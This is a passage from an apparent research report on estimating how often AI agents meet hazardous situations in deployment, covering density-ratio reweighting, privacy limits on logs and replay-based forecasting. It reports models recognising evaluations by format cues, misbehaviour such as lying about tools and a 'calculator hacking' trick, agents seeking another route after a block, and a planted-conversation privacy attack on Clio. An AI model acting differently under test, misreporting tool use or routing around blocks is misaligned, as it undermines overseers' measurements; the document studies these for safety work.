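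The model's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. The production conversations it mistook for evaluations came mostly from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Williams and colleagues tested evaluations, not training environments. Evaluations are used here as a stand-in for synthetic training tasks, which developers often write in similar ways. If 98.9% of training tasks look artificial, then 1.1% pass as real, while 94.62% of deployment tasks do. The weights are:

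| Verdict | Share of deployment | Share of training | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks real | 94.62% | 1.1% | 86 | 94.62% |
| Looks artificial | 5.38% | 98.9% | 0.054 | 5.38% |

In a set of 10,000 training tasks, 110 would carry about 95% of the total weight. The effective sample size as a fraction of the actual size is 1/Σ q·w², or about 1.2%, so the 10,000 tasks would give roughly the precision of 123. A more detailed classifier with accurate weights cannot improve on this, because splitting the two groups further cannot make the weights more even. For the evaluations that the model recognised 100% of the time, no task passes as real, so no task can represent the missing 94.62% of deployment.

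The weights also fail to correct the frequency of hazards. Suppose 20% of the training tasks are hazardous, compared with 1 in 10,000 in deployment, and that hazardous and ordinary tasks are equally likely to look artificial. Then 22 of the 110 realistic tasks are hazardous, and each gets a weight of 86 instead of the correct 0.0005. Hazards still make up 20% of the weighted mix because the classifier has learned to detect format, which in this example is unrelated to whether a task is hazardous.

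Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the general problem a density chasm. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly but still estimate the ratio poorly. They found that this happens when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over deployment examples, exceeds about 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). At a log-ratio of 20, an example is about 485 million times as likely in one distribution as in the other.

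Ordinary text can reach that distance quickly. If the tokens (words or parts of words) in a deployment task are on average 1% more likely in deployment than in training, the log-ratio grows by about 0.01 per token and reaches 20 after 2,000 tokens.

More data helps very little. Rhodes and colleagues estimated the density ratio between a very narrow bell curve and a wide one, using 10,000 samples and a classifier with a single parameter, and the estimate was still far from the true ratio. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the cause for a classifier trained to tell images from noise. The classifier reaches very high accuracy before learning anything meaningful about images, and then practically stops updating.

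Long trajectories make the problem worse. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang et al., 2026) shows that the average squared weight grows exponentially with the number of steps if the ratios at each step are independent and similarly distributed. If one step alone leaves an effective sample size of 95%, its average squared weight is about 1.05. After 50 such steps, the average squared weight is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5, and the effective sample size is below 9%. After 200 steps, the effective sample size is about 0.006%. Classifying only the starting task avoids this growth but doesn't remove the gap between synthetic and real requests.

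### Restricting the classifier to features that matter for harm

The developer can keep format cues, such as a file called solution.py, from directly affecting the weight by withholding them from the classifier. Instead of the full text, the classifier could receive the agent's permissions, whether the target system is in production, whether backups exist, how many rows a command could affect and whether the instruction names its target.

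Some features will still contain cues that identify training tasks. For example, if every synthetic database contains exactly 100 rows, the row count identifies training tasks as reliably as the file name did. Judging whether an instruction is ambiguous also takes a language model or a person, which reintroduces the labelling errors that the classifier was supposed to avoid. Any difference that the developer leaves out of the features stays uncorrected.

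Pampari and Ermon learn the features automatically, by training a network to produce features that look alike in both sets, and estimate the ratio from those. This increases the overlap and reduces the variance of the weights, though they expect it to improve on unweighted data rather than correct it perfectly. The serious drawback for hazard weights is that the network may remove the difference in hazard frequency together with the difference in format. If the features were perfectly alike in both sets, every weight would be 1, and hazards would keep their inflated share.

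Coarse strata are the simplest version of this remedy. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026), which uses a similar ratio to steer image generators, notes that when the categories are discrete, one can estimate the two frequencies and divide. Fang and colleagues likewise observe that when only the class frequencies differ, one can find the weight by counting. With four strata, format can't affect the weights unless it affects how people sort the tasks. However, synthetic and real tasks may still differ within each stratum.

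### Telescoping, capping and mixing

Rhodes and colleagues cross the chasm in small steps. They create a series of intermediate datasets between p and q, train a classifier to separate each neighbouring pair, and multiply the ratios:

p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (pₘ₋₁/pₘ)

Splitting a gap of 20 nats into ten steps gives an average of 2 nats per step, or a ratio of about 7, which a classifier can estimate well. Each example in the intermediate datasets blends a pair of examples or, for discrete data, takes some parts from one and the rest from the other.

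Each classifier trains on only two neighbouring datasets, but the developer has to apply every classifier to the same task. Rhodes and colleagues found no problem with this in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that it can make the final ratio seriously inaccurate, and proposes training one classifier to distinguish all the datasets at once instead.

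A more basic difficulty with agent tasks is that half of a real request joined to half of a synthetic repository may not be a task anyone could carry out. Even a perfect estimate of the ratio also does not create overlap between real and synthetic tasks. If the true weights reduce 10,000 tasks to an effective sample size of 123 (1.2%), telescoping will estimate those weights more accurately but will not increase the effective sample size.

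Capping the weights trades accuracy for stability, but in this example the gain in stability is small. With a cap of 10, the realistic tasks carry 67% of the total weight instead of 95%, so the weighted mix no longer matches deployment. The effective sample size only doubles, to about 2.4%, because the same 110 tasks still dominate.

Adding real tasks to the training mix works much better. If half of the tasks are replayed from deployment and half are synthetic, the correct weight is p divided by the average of p and q, which cannot exceed 2. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* studies this bounded ratio and describes estimating it without a classifier as generally robust to poor overlap. With the evaluation figures, realistic tasks would get a weight of about 1.98 and artificial ones about 0.10, and the effective sample size would rise from 1.2% to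 about 53%. The developer would need permission to train on users' tasks and a way to rebuild the systems those users were working on. The real half would also contain almost no hazards, so the hazardous cases would still have to come from the synthetic half.

### Making the training environment harder to recognise

If synthetic tasks looked real, the classifier would have to rely on the remaining differences, including danger. Williams and colleagues tested how closely a language model could imitate the results of an agent's tool calls. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees worked with Codex, its coding agent, from a subset of traffic for which the full state of the code was available. They compared the original continuation of a real conversation with a continuation of the same conversation in which another model invented the tool results. They gave both to a discriminator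 based on GPT-5.4, in random order, and it had to pick the real one.

The discriminator mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no special help. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. After eight rounds of improving the instructions for both the simulator and the discriminator, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

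Both versions began with the same real conversation, so the test covers simulated tool results but not invented requests. This discriminator could not tell the two versions apart, but a domain classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples might find cues it missed. The method also requires stored code, past tool results and a second model running throughout each session.

Reusing real conversations can still remove most of the format gap. In a separate test, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to continue real ChatGPT conversations, and the evaluation detector flagged the results at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. At the upper end of that range, it would flag about 14% instead of 98.9%, which gives an effective sample size of about 94% by the same calculation as before.

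A developer could oversample hazardous situations while keeping the realism of logged tasks by taking a harmless logged task and changing one fact, such as making the test database a live one. The two versions would share a format, so the classifier would have to rely on the change to the database to separate them. The developer would know how often it made such changes, but not how often real users bring the hazardous version.

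### The classifier still needs real hazards

Even if the format problems are solved and the classifier recognises hazardous tasks perfectly, the estimated weights still have sampling error. A set of 100,000 logs with a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 contains about 10 hazards. The standard error of a count of 10 is about √10, or 32% of the count, and the 95% range for the expected number is about 5 to 18. If hazards make up 20% of the training tasks, the corresponding range for their weight is about 0.00024 to 0.00092. No choice of classifier can reduce this error without further assumptions, because the logs contain only about 10 real hazards from which to estimate the frequency.

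*E-valuator* (2025) used simple logistic regression on a few hundred agent trajectories to estimate density ratios, which were good enough to control the false alarm rate in monitoring. However, it compares two classes of trajectory rather than deployment with training, and a few hundred deployment logs would usually contain no hazards.

The classifier's one real advantage over a hand count is that it needs no hazard labels, so it can use every log. Ten million logs would contain about 1,000 hazards, which would reduce the random error to about 3%. But if the developer has 100,000 training tasks and discards logs to balance the two sets, only about 10 of those hazards remain. It is better to keep all the logs and count each one as 1/100 of an example in the classifier's loss.

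Standard training also barely penalizes errors in the hazard weight. With 100,000 logs and 100,000 training tasks, the pool contains 10 real hazards and 20,000 synthetic ones, so the correct probability that a hazardous task came from the logs is about 0.0005. A classifier that outputs 0.001 doubles the weight, but its average loss rises by only about 0.000015 nats per task. Ordinary training noise or a mild penalty on model complexity would hide a difference that small.

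A classifier can appear to overcome the shortage of logged cases by generalising from more common features. For example, logistic regression without interaction terms adds separate contributions from write access, an ambiguous instruction and a missing backup, so it will give a confident weight to the combination even if the logs contain no case with all three. This repeats the error of multiplying the frequencies of precursors that tend to occur together.

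A more reliable design splits the weight into two factors, as Fang and colleagues do for classes of images:

w(x) = [p(s)/q(s)] · [p(x | s)/q(x | s)]

The first factor corrects the frequency of the stratum, and the second corrects the mix of tasks within it. The developer can get the first from audited counts. They can then use a domain classifier only for the second factor in the ordinary stratum, where both sets contain thousands of examples. The hazardous stratum has 10 real cases, too few to train a classifier, so the second factor has to stay at 1 there. This assumes that the synthetic hazards resemble the real ones, which a reviewer can at least check by reading the 10 cases.

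## What privacy limits remove from deployment logs

Counting hazards and training a domain classifier both rely on deployment logs, and the examples so far have assumed that the developer can read all of them. But privacy rules and customer contracts keep many users out of the logs and stop people from checking labels by hand. They can also require small groups to be hidden and random noise to be added to the counts. Collecting more logs under the same rules does not correct the resulting errors.

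### Users missing from the sample

The 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out temporary chats and all employee, enterprise, API and Codex traffic. It also left out conversations with file attachments, which the pipeline could not process.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic set similar limits while letting three outside research groups study Claude use. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the pilot used no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. The Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had opted in to the use of their data for improving models.

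These gaps matter for agent hazards because an agent with access to a company's production database probably runs under a business or API account. If v is the share of traffic that the developer can see,

overall rate = v · (visible rate) + (1 − v) · (hidden rate)

Suppose the developer sees 40% of traffic and finds hazards in 1 of every 10,000 tasks there. If the hidden rate is between zero and ten times the visible rate, the overall rate is between 0.4 and 6.4 in 10,000. If the hazardous stratum makes up 20% of training, its weight could be from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Collecting ten times as many logs from the same 40% of traffic would leave this range unchanged, but seeing 90% of traffic would narrow the overall rate to between 0.9 and 1.9 in 10,000.

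The factor of ten is a judgement, and even the direction of the difference is uncertain. Businesses give agents access to more valuable systems, but they may also keep better backups and require more approvals. Some consumer traffic is also consequential. In Anthropic's pilot, Stanford researchers found that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo.

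Reweighting can correct part of the gap. Suppose individuals produce 90% of the visible tasks and small firms 10%, but billing records show that the true split is 70% to 30%. If the hazard rate per 10,000 tasks is 0.5 for individuals and 5 for firms, reweighting raises the estimated average from 0.95 to 1.85. This assumes that firms that share their data resemble firms that refuse, but firms with sensitive customer records have more reason to refuse. Reweighting also can't account for enterprise customers if the logs contain none of them.

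Changes in who consents to data sharing can also look like changes in how people use the agent. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the events that could change which conversations are available to them. If some firms in the example opted out and firms' share of visible tasks fell from 10% to 5%, the unadjusted hazard rate would drop by about a quarter, even though people used the agent exactly as before.

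Retention rules limit how far back a developer can look, because a developer who revises the definition of a hazard can count it again only in logs that still exist. According to Plushcap's (2025) summary, Anthropic's August 2025 terms set a five-year retention period for consumers who opt in and did not cover commercial or API customers. That period may be out of date, since ConductAtlas, which tracks policy changes, reports that Anthropic replaced its privacy policy with effect from 8 July 2026.

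### Missing links and missing checks

Logs that reach the developer may still lack the structure needed to count hazards. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, for example, the API data did not link requests to sessions. Anthropic could link requests in Claude Code, its own product, but that traffic is overwhelmingly software engineering.

Removing user identifiers also makes it harder to judge how precise an estimate is, because the developer cannot tell which sessions share a user. Ten hazards from ten different users give a random error of about 32%. If two users each produced five of them, the error is about 71%, because the estimate depends on whether those two users happened to be in the sample.

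Automatic redaction can remove the evidence of a hazard. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied Bing Copilot conversations, but filters deleted phone numbers, email addresses and credit card numbers before the researchers received the data. Suppose an agent is about to email one customer's details to another. If a filter has deleted both addresses, a detector may be unable to tell that they belong to different people. Replacing each address with a consistent label, such as "customer A", would preserve the distinction.

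Being unable to read the logs at all is a more serious loss. Privacy constraints prevented Anthropic from manually inspecting the data behind its tool-call study, so it validated Claude's classifications on internal data where possible. Without human labels from the same traffic, a developer knows the share of calls flagged but not how many of the flags are false. The earlier detector caught 83% of dangerous calls and flagged 0.408% of all calls. If its false positive rate is unknown, the true prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 49 in 10,000. Internal data can supply a false positive rate, but even a slightly different rate in customer traffic would make the estimate unreliable.

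### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's main tool for studying conversations without reading them is Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with these steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
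2. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm (k-means) groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
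6. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad categories to narrow ones, for analysts to explore.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% of them to the right broad category. They estimated that it costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

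These results show that Clio can map common uses cheaply, but it groups conversations by topic and doesn't count hazards. A request to clear out old accounts from a live database reads much like the same request for a test database, so the clustering step may put both under "database maintenance". The hazardous cases would then be in the data but not counted separately. Anthropic reports that cluster labels don't clearly describe about 3% of the conversations they cover. In a sample of 250,000, that is 7,500 conversations, while a hazard with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would account for 25.

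The cluster labels can also exaggerate danger. Anthropic says the instructions for writing them slightly favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, and that asking for a problem in every conversation will produce one even when nothing went wrong. It advises researchers not to measure prevalence from these clusters and to use classifiers with fixed categories instead. For a training weight, this means asking a multiple-choice question about each task, with "no hazard" as an option, and counting the answers.

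### Why minimum group sizes hide rare hazards

Fixed categories avoid the clustering problem, but Anthropic also suppresses any category with too few users. If a category needs at least m conversations and the sample contains N, the lowest frequency that can appear is m/N. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports only on groups of more than 200 users. The table shows the lowest visible frequency if each conversation comes from a different user:

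| Minimum group size | Sample of 250,000 | Sample of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 8 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |

A minimum group size removes rare hazards first because they form the smallest groups, and dividing them into strata makes each group smaller. If a million tasks included 100 hazards and the minimum were 50, the hazards would be kept as a single category, but all would be removed if the developer split them into four strata of 25. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare but consequential behaviour.

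A missing category should not be recorded as zero. If a category needs at least 50 conversations to appear, one missing from a sample of 250,000 could still have a frequency of up to about 2 in 10,000. If it also needs a minimum number of users or customers, its frequency could be higher still, because one company's agent could produce thousands of hazardous tasks without the category appearing. Anthropic's tool-call study excluded clusters with too few customers, so its highest published risk score may not be the highest in the data.

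Subtraction can recover a hidden count when only one category is suppressed. In Anthropic's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. If several categories are suppressed, subtraction gives only their total.

For safety investigations at Anthropic, Tamkin and colleagues turn off Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check, and they can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see the results. A developer with similar arrangements could count rare hazards internally if its terms and policies allow it. Outside researchers could not check the count because they receive only the published clusters.

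### The case for the limits

Conversations withheld for privacy contain a lot of personal information. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million ChatGPT messages. They then removed messages in which users had explicitly described themselves and asked a language model to infer each user's age, gender and country from the rest. The model identified some users' traits correctly, which exposed them, but it also labelled half of the women as men, and such errors could cause a different kind of harm. Agent logs may also contain source code, passwords and the records of customers who never gave consent.

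Removing names and grouping conversations may not protect people enough. Annamalai and colleagues built a local copy of Clio and tested an attack on it. They showed that an attacker who knew a few facts about a person and could plant conversations in the data could extract that person's medical history from the cluster summaries. The attack succeeded on up to 65% of the targeted synthetic medical conversations, with almost no false answers. The automatic privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

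Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real system because it announces the period a study covers only afterwards, and planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. It also gave researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's published clusters, and they identified none. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test an attacker who could plant conversations, and that opening the system to outside researchers gives more people the knowledge and motive to try. They also found that fewer conversations are vulnerable in larger datasets, which partly supports Anthropic's view. Neither side has tested the attack on the live system.

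The Imperial researchers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which would hide more hazards. Privacy and hazard reporting conflict here because an unusual accident at a single company could identify that company. But setting a training weight requires only the number of such accidents, not descriptions of them, and publishing a number carries much less risk.

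### Counting with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single user's data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, adding or removing one user can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.72. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Many systems use a looser version, which adds a very small probability δ to this bound.

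A count is usually given ε-differential privacy by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. If one user can change the count by at most Δ, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2 · Δ/ε. Suppose there are 1,000,000 users and 10 hazards, with ε = 1. If each user can add at most one hazard to the count, the standard deviation is about 1.4. If each can add up to 20, it is about 28.

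In both cases, a central server receives the true data and adds noise once. Under local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise before sending anything. In randomised response, the device sends the true answer to "did a hazard occur?" with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1, and the opposite answer otherwise. A million devices would send about 269,000 false "yes" answers, with a standard deviation of about 443. Ten users with real hazards would raise the expected number of "yes" answers by less than 5. After correcting for the false answers, the estimated number of users with hazards has a standard deviation of about 960.

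| Method (ε = 1) | Standard deviation of noise | 95% range around a true count of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Central, at most 1 per user | 1.4 | 7 to 13 |
| Central, at most 20 per user | 28 | −50 to 70 |
| Local randomised response | 960 | about −1,870 to 1,890 |

Central noise, which is added to the total, contributes little error if each user is limited to one hazard. A count of 10 already has a sampling error of about 3.2, more than twice the privacy noise. Local noise, which is added to each user's report, makes a count that small useless. Its standard deviation falls to 10% of the count only when about 9,600 of the million users, nearly 1%, have had a hazard.

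The per-user limit also introduces error. If five users meet one hazard each and a sixth meets 20, a developer who sets the limit at one counts 6 hazards instead of 25. Raising the limit to 20 lets the developer count all 25, but the noise is then larger than the count. The developer also needs to know whether the privacy guarantee covers a single upload or everything a user sends. If it covers a single upload and a user sends 20, protecting all 20 takes 20 times as much noise.

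Repeated counting also weakens the privacy protection. Under the simplest rule, the ε values of separate results add up. If a developer publishes a count every week for a year and wants a total ε of 1, each count gets an ε of 1/52 and noise with a standard deviation of about 74.

Splitting hazard counts into many strata before adding privacy noise can inflate the total. The operations benchmark, for example, has 2,208 combinations of task and instruction. If each user adds at most one count in total, the noise in each stratum has a standard deviation of only 1.4. But if the developer replaces negative counts with zero, each empty stratum adds half a hazard on average, which produces about 1,100 false hazards compared with 10 real ones. The developer can avoid this bias by keeping the negative values until after adding up the strata, although the total then has a standard deviation of about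 66.

The developer also has to list the strata before the count starts. If the system discovers categories from the data, a category's name alone could reveal that a particular person did something unusual, so the system publishes only categories with noisy counts above a threshold. In a standard method with ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 100 million, the threshold is about 19 users, so a hazard that affects 10 users would almost never appear. If the developer names the category in advance, the system can publish its noisy count however small it is.

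### Private analytics in use

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses this kind of counting to study how people use Recorder, a transcription app on Pixel phones. Each phone encrypts a transcript and specifies which programs may process it. Those programs run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to keep the server's operator from seeing the data. A small language model sorts the transcripts into topics, and only a noisy count of each topic leaves the environment.

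The analyst can change the question the language model answers without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the noise protects the counts whatever the question. This would suit a developer who is still revising the definition of a hazard, although each upload expires and can contribute to only a limited number of results. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, say the system supports categories listed in advance as well as those discovered from the data. They also say the protected unit is one upload from a device, whereas Lagzdin and Ramage say the guarantee applies to a user, with ε = 1. The two descriptions are equivalent only if each user contributes a single upload.

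*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) describes a system that handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch and runs a model with 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors. If 1 in 10,000 agent tasks were hazardous, a full batch would contain about 10 hazards. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.4% would add about 400 false alarms, far more than the privacy noise, and the privacy limits would prevent anyone from reading the flagged tasks to find the real hazards. A stronger model could recheck the flagged tasks inside the protected environment, but it might make the same mistakes. Tandon also says that speed and memory make models above 20 billion parameters a significant challenge.

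Google's Urania system looks for topics without a preset list. It groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm, counts keywords in each group with added noise, and gives only the common keywords to a language model to summarise (Knop and Liu, 2025, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*). Stronger privacy settings produced fewer, less precise groups, so topic coverage fell. An attack that tried to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a version without privacy protection (0.5 is random guessing). That version was a simplified imitation of Clio without its safeguards, so the gap does not show how much safer Urania is than Clio itself.

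Researchers have since used Urania on prompts for Google's image generator, Nano Banana. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) adds multiple-choice questions about each conversation and also protects the answers with differential privacy. This is close to what a developer would need to count hazards by stratum. But none of these systems can restore users who are missing from the logs. The Recorder study covers only people who turned on a setting to share data, and an agent developer would probably face the same restriction.

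### Panels, staff traffic and public data

A developer who cannot read most of its logs could recruit a panel of users who agree to let reviewers read theirs. The researchers who recorded everyday driving also relied on volunteers. Suppose 2,000 people each contribute 50 agent tasks. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 100,000 tasks would contain about 10 hazards, too few to estimate the frequency precisely. But the earlier detector would flag about 408 tasks. Reviewers could read those in about 34 hours, and about 8 of them would be real hazards.

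Reviewers can also use the panel to measure the detector's error rates. The developer needs these rates to correct a private count of flags from the other users. This works only if the panel's tasks resemble the other users' tasks.

Staff traffic offers more detail. A reviewer with the stored code from OpenAI's 120,000 employee Codex sessions could check whether a command would have reached a live system. But if 1 in 10,000 sessions contained a hazard, the set would include only about 12, and staff at an AI company may use agents differently from customers.

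Outside auditors can use public conversation data. The best-known collection is WildChat, which researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each answer 100,000 WildChat prompts, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those later seen in ChatGPT. The estimates differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

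An outside auditor would usually lack access to the model's private reasoning, which helps to identify deception. For the kinds of misbehaviour whose detection depends on this reasoning, estimates were off by an average factor of 3.1 without it and 2.5 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A factor of 2.44 would be good for a hazard frequency, but the test measured how often models failed across a set of conversations, not how often hazardous situations arose. The mix of conversations also differs from current use. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat. LMSYS, another public collection, contained more attempts to test models' limits. In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic had the outside researchers try their questions on WildChat first, and some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

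Williams and colleagues say that agents would need separate validation, because their test compared one set of chats with another. A model cannot delete a database in a chat without tools, so the frequency of that hazard there is zero, however often coding agents meet it. WildChat can still help a developer test the wording of a question about ambiguous instructions, because anyone can read the conversations and check the answers. But hazard frequencies have to come from records of agents at work.

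## Estimating frequencies for a new agent and changing use

Before a release, a developer has deployment logs only from earlier agents. Users may bring the new agent different tasks and give it more access, and the agent may reach different states on the same tasks. An estimate of p from the earlier logs can therefore be wrong for the new agent even if it is accurate for the earlier ones.

Suppose an agent has write access to production databases in 5% of its tasks, and 20 in every 10,000 of those tasks involve a dangerous deletion request. If such requests never occur in other tasks, the overall frequency is 1 in 10,000. Users then give the agent's successor production access in 15% of tasks. If the additional tasks are as risky as the old ones, the overall frequency triples to 3 in 10,000. But the users who had previously withheld access may be more careful, with only 10 dangerous requests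 per 10,000 tasks. The overall frequency would then be 0.05 × 20 + 0.10 × 10 = 2 in 10,000. Developers could detect the rise to 15% from permission settings within days of launch, but they would need newly labelled logs to estimate how risky the additional tasks are.

### How the use of one coding agent changed

Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, the periods in which it works without stopping. The 99.9th percentile, which only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so a developer who tracked only the median would have missed the change.

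A change in only the longest turns can greatly affect how often a rare hazard occurs. At the start of that period, about 0.1% of turns lasted longer than 25 minutes. If a tenth of those turns reached a hazardous state and no shorter turn did, the frequency would be 1 in 10,000 turns. If the share of these long turns then doubled to 0.2%, the frequency would double too.

The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Frequencies can therefore change gradually between releases as well as suddenly at them. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January, so a developer who had extrapolated the earlier growth would soon have been wrong. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

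Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt more often too, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they are still monitoring the agent.

These figures compare users at different levels of experience, so the average across all users can move the other way. If new and experienced users each account for half of all sessions, the average rate of full approval is 30%. If an influx of newcomers raises new users' share of sessions to 75%, the average falls to 25%, even though no individual has become more cautious. Newcomers have probably been arriving quickly, since a later Anthropic analysis found that the share of GitHub projects using coding agents had more than doubled since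 late 2025.

A product decision can change access much faster. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had chosen another default. On 22 October, it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. Before the August change, the standard setting asked users to approve each action, but they accepted 97% of the prompts and started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks off. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

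A dangerous deletion is still available to the agent after the change, so the request counts as hazardous under either setting. But the agent now works for longer without stopping, and after a block it usually looks for another route, which can take it into states that older logs rarely contain. A detector that uses a user's refusal as a sign of danger will find fewer refusals and may report a false drop in hazards. Auto mode also sets aside users' own broadest rules, so the classifier now checks some commands that used to run unchecked.

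Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. If hazardous and ordinary tasks both increase by 25%, the number of accidents may rise, but p and the training weight stay the same.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues is the most thorough published attempt to forecast a new model's behaviour from old logs. They drew user messages at random from an older model's conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, fabricated facts and lying about tools. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. The same grader later checked real traffic from the new model.

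Roughly 700,000 of the study's 1.3 million or so conversations came from GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 came from each of three earlier models. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved their method and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at its measured rates until the next day, so they made both sets of forecasts without knowing the outcome.

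OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and actual rates for 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that earlier models had failed on. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. With only 13 cases, the simulation's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 64%.

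The correlation is weak evidence for the simulation because the 20 behaviours ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and any method that ranks common behaviours above rare ones will get a high correlation. Calculated from the published figures for that model, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

The registered test came to a similar conclusion. On average, the simulation did not score better than assuming that nothing had changed (p = 0.66). Two common behaviours had the most influence on the score and nearly cancelled out:

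| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, the browser-tool trick that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The forecast rate was about 21 times too low, while the previous model's rate was about 3 times too low.

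The simulation's estimate was closer to the actual new rate than the previous rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Before a release, a developer doesn't know which behaviours will change. For a similar new agent, the old hazard frequency is a reasonable starting point, and the developer should have specific evidence, such as a change in permissions, before moving far from it.

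### Separating changed contexts from faulty replay

A forecast can fail because the new model receives different conversations from the old one, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying its own contexts, against its real traffic | Replay environment |
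| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's contexts, against replaying its own | Contexts |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's contexts, against its real traffic | Both |

The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If changed contexts make a forecast too high by a factor of two and a faulty environment makes it too low by the same factor, the forecast will be right by accident.

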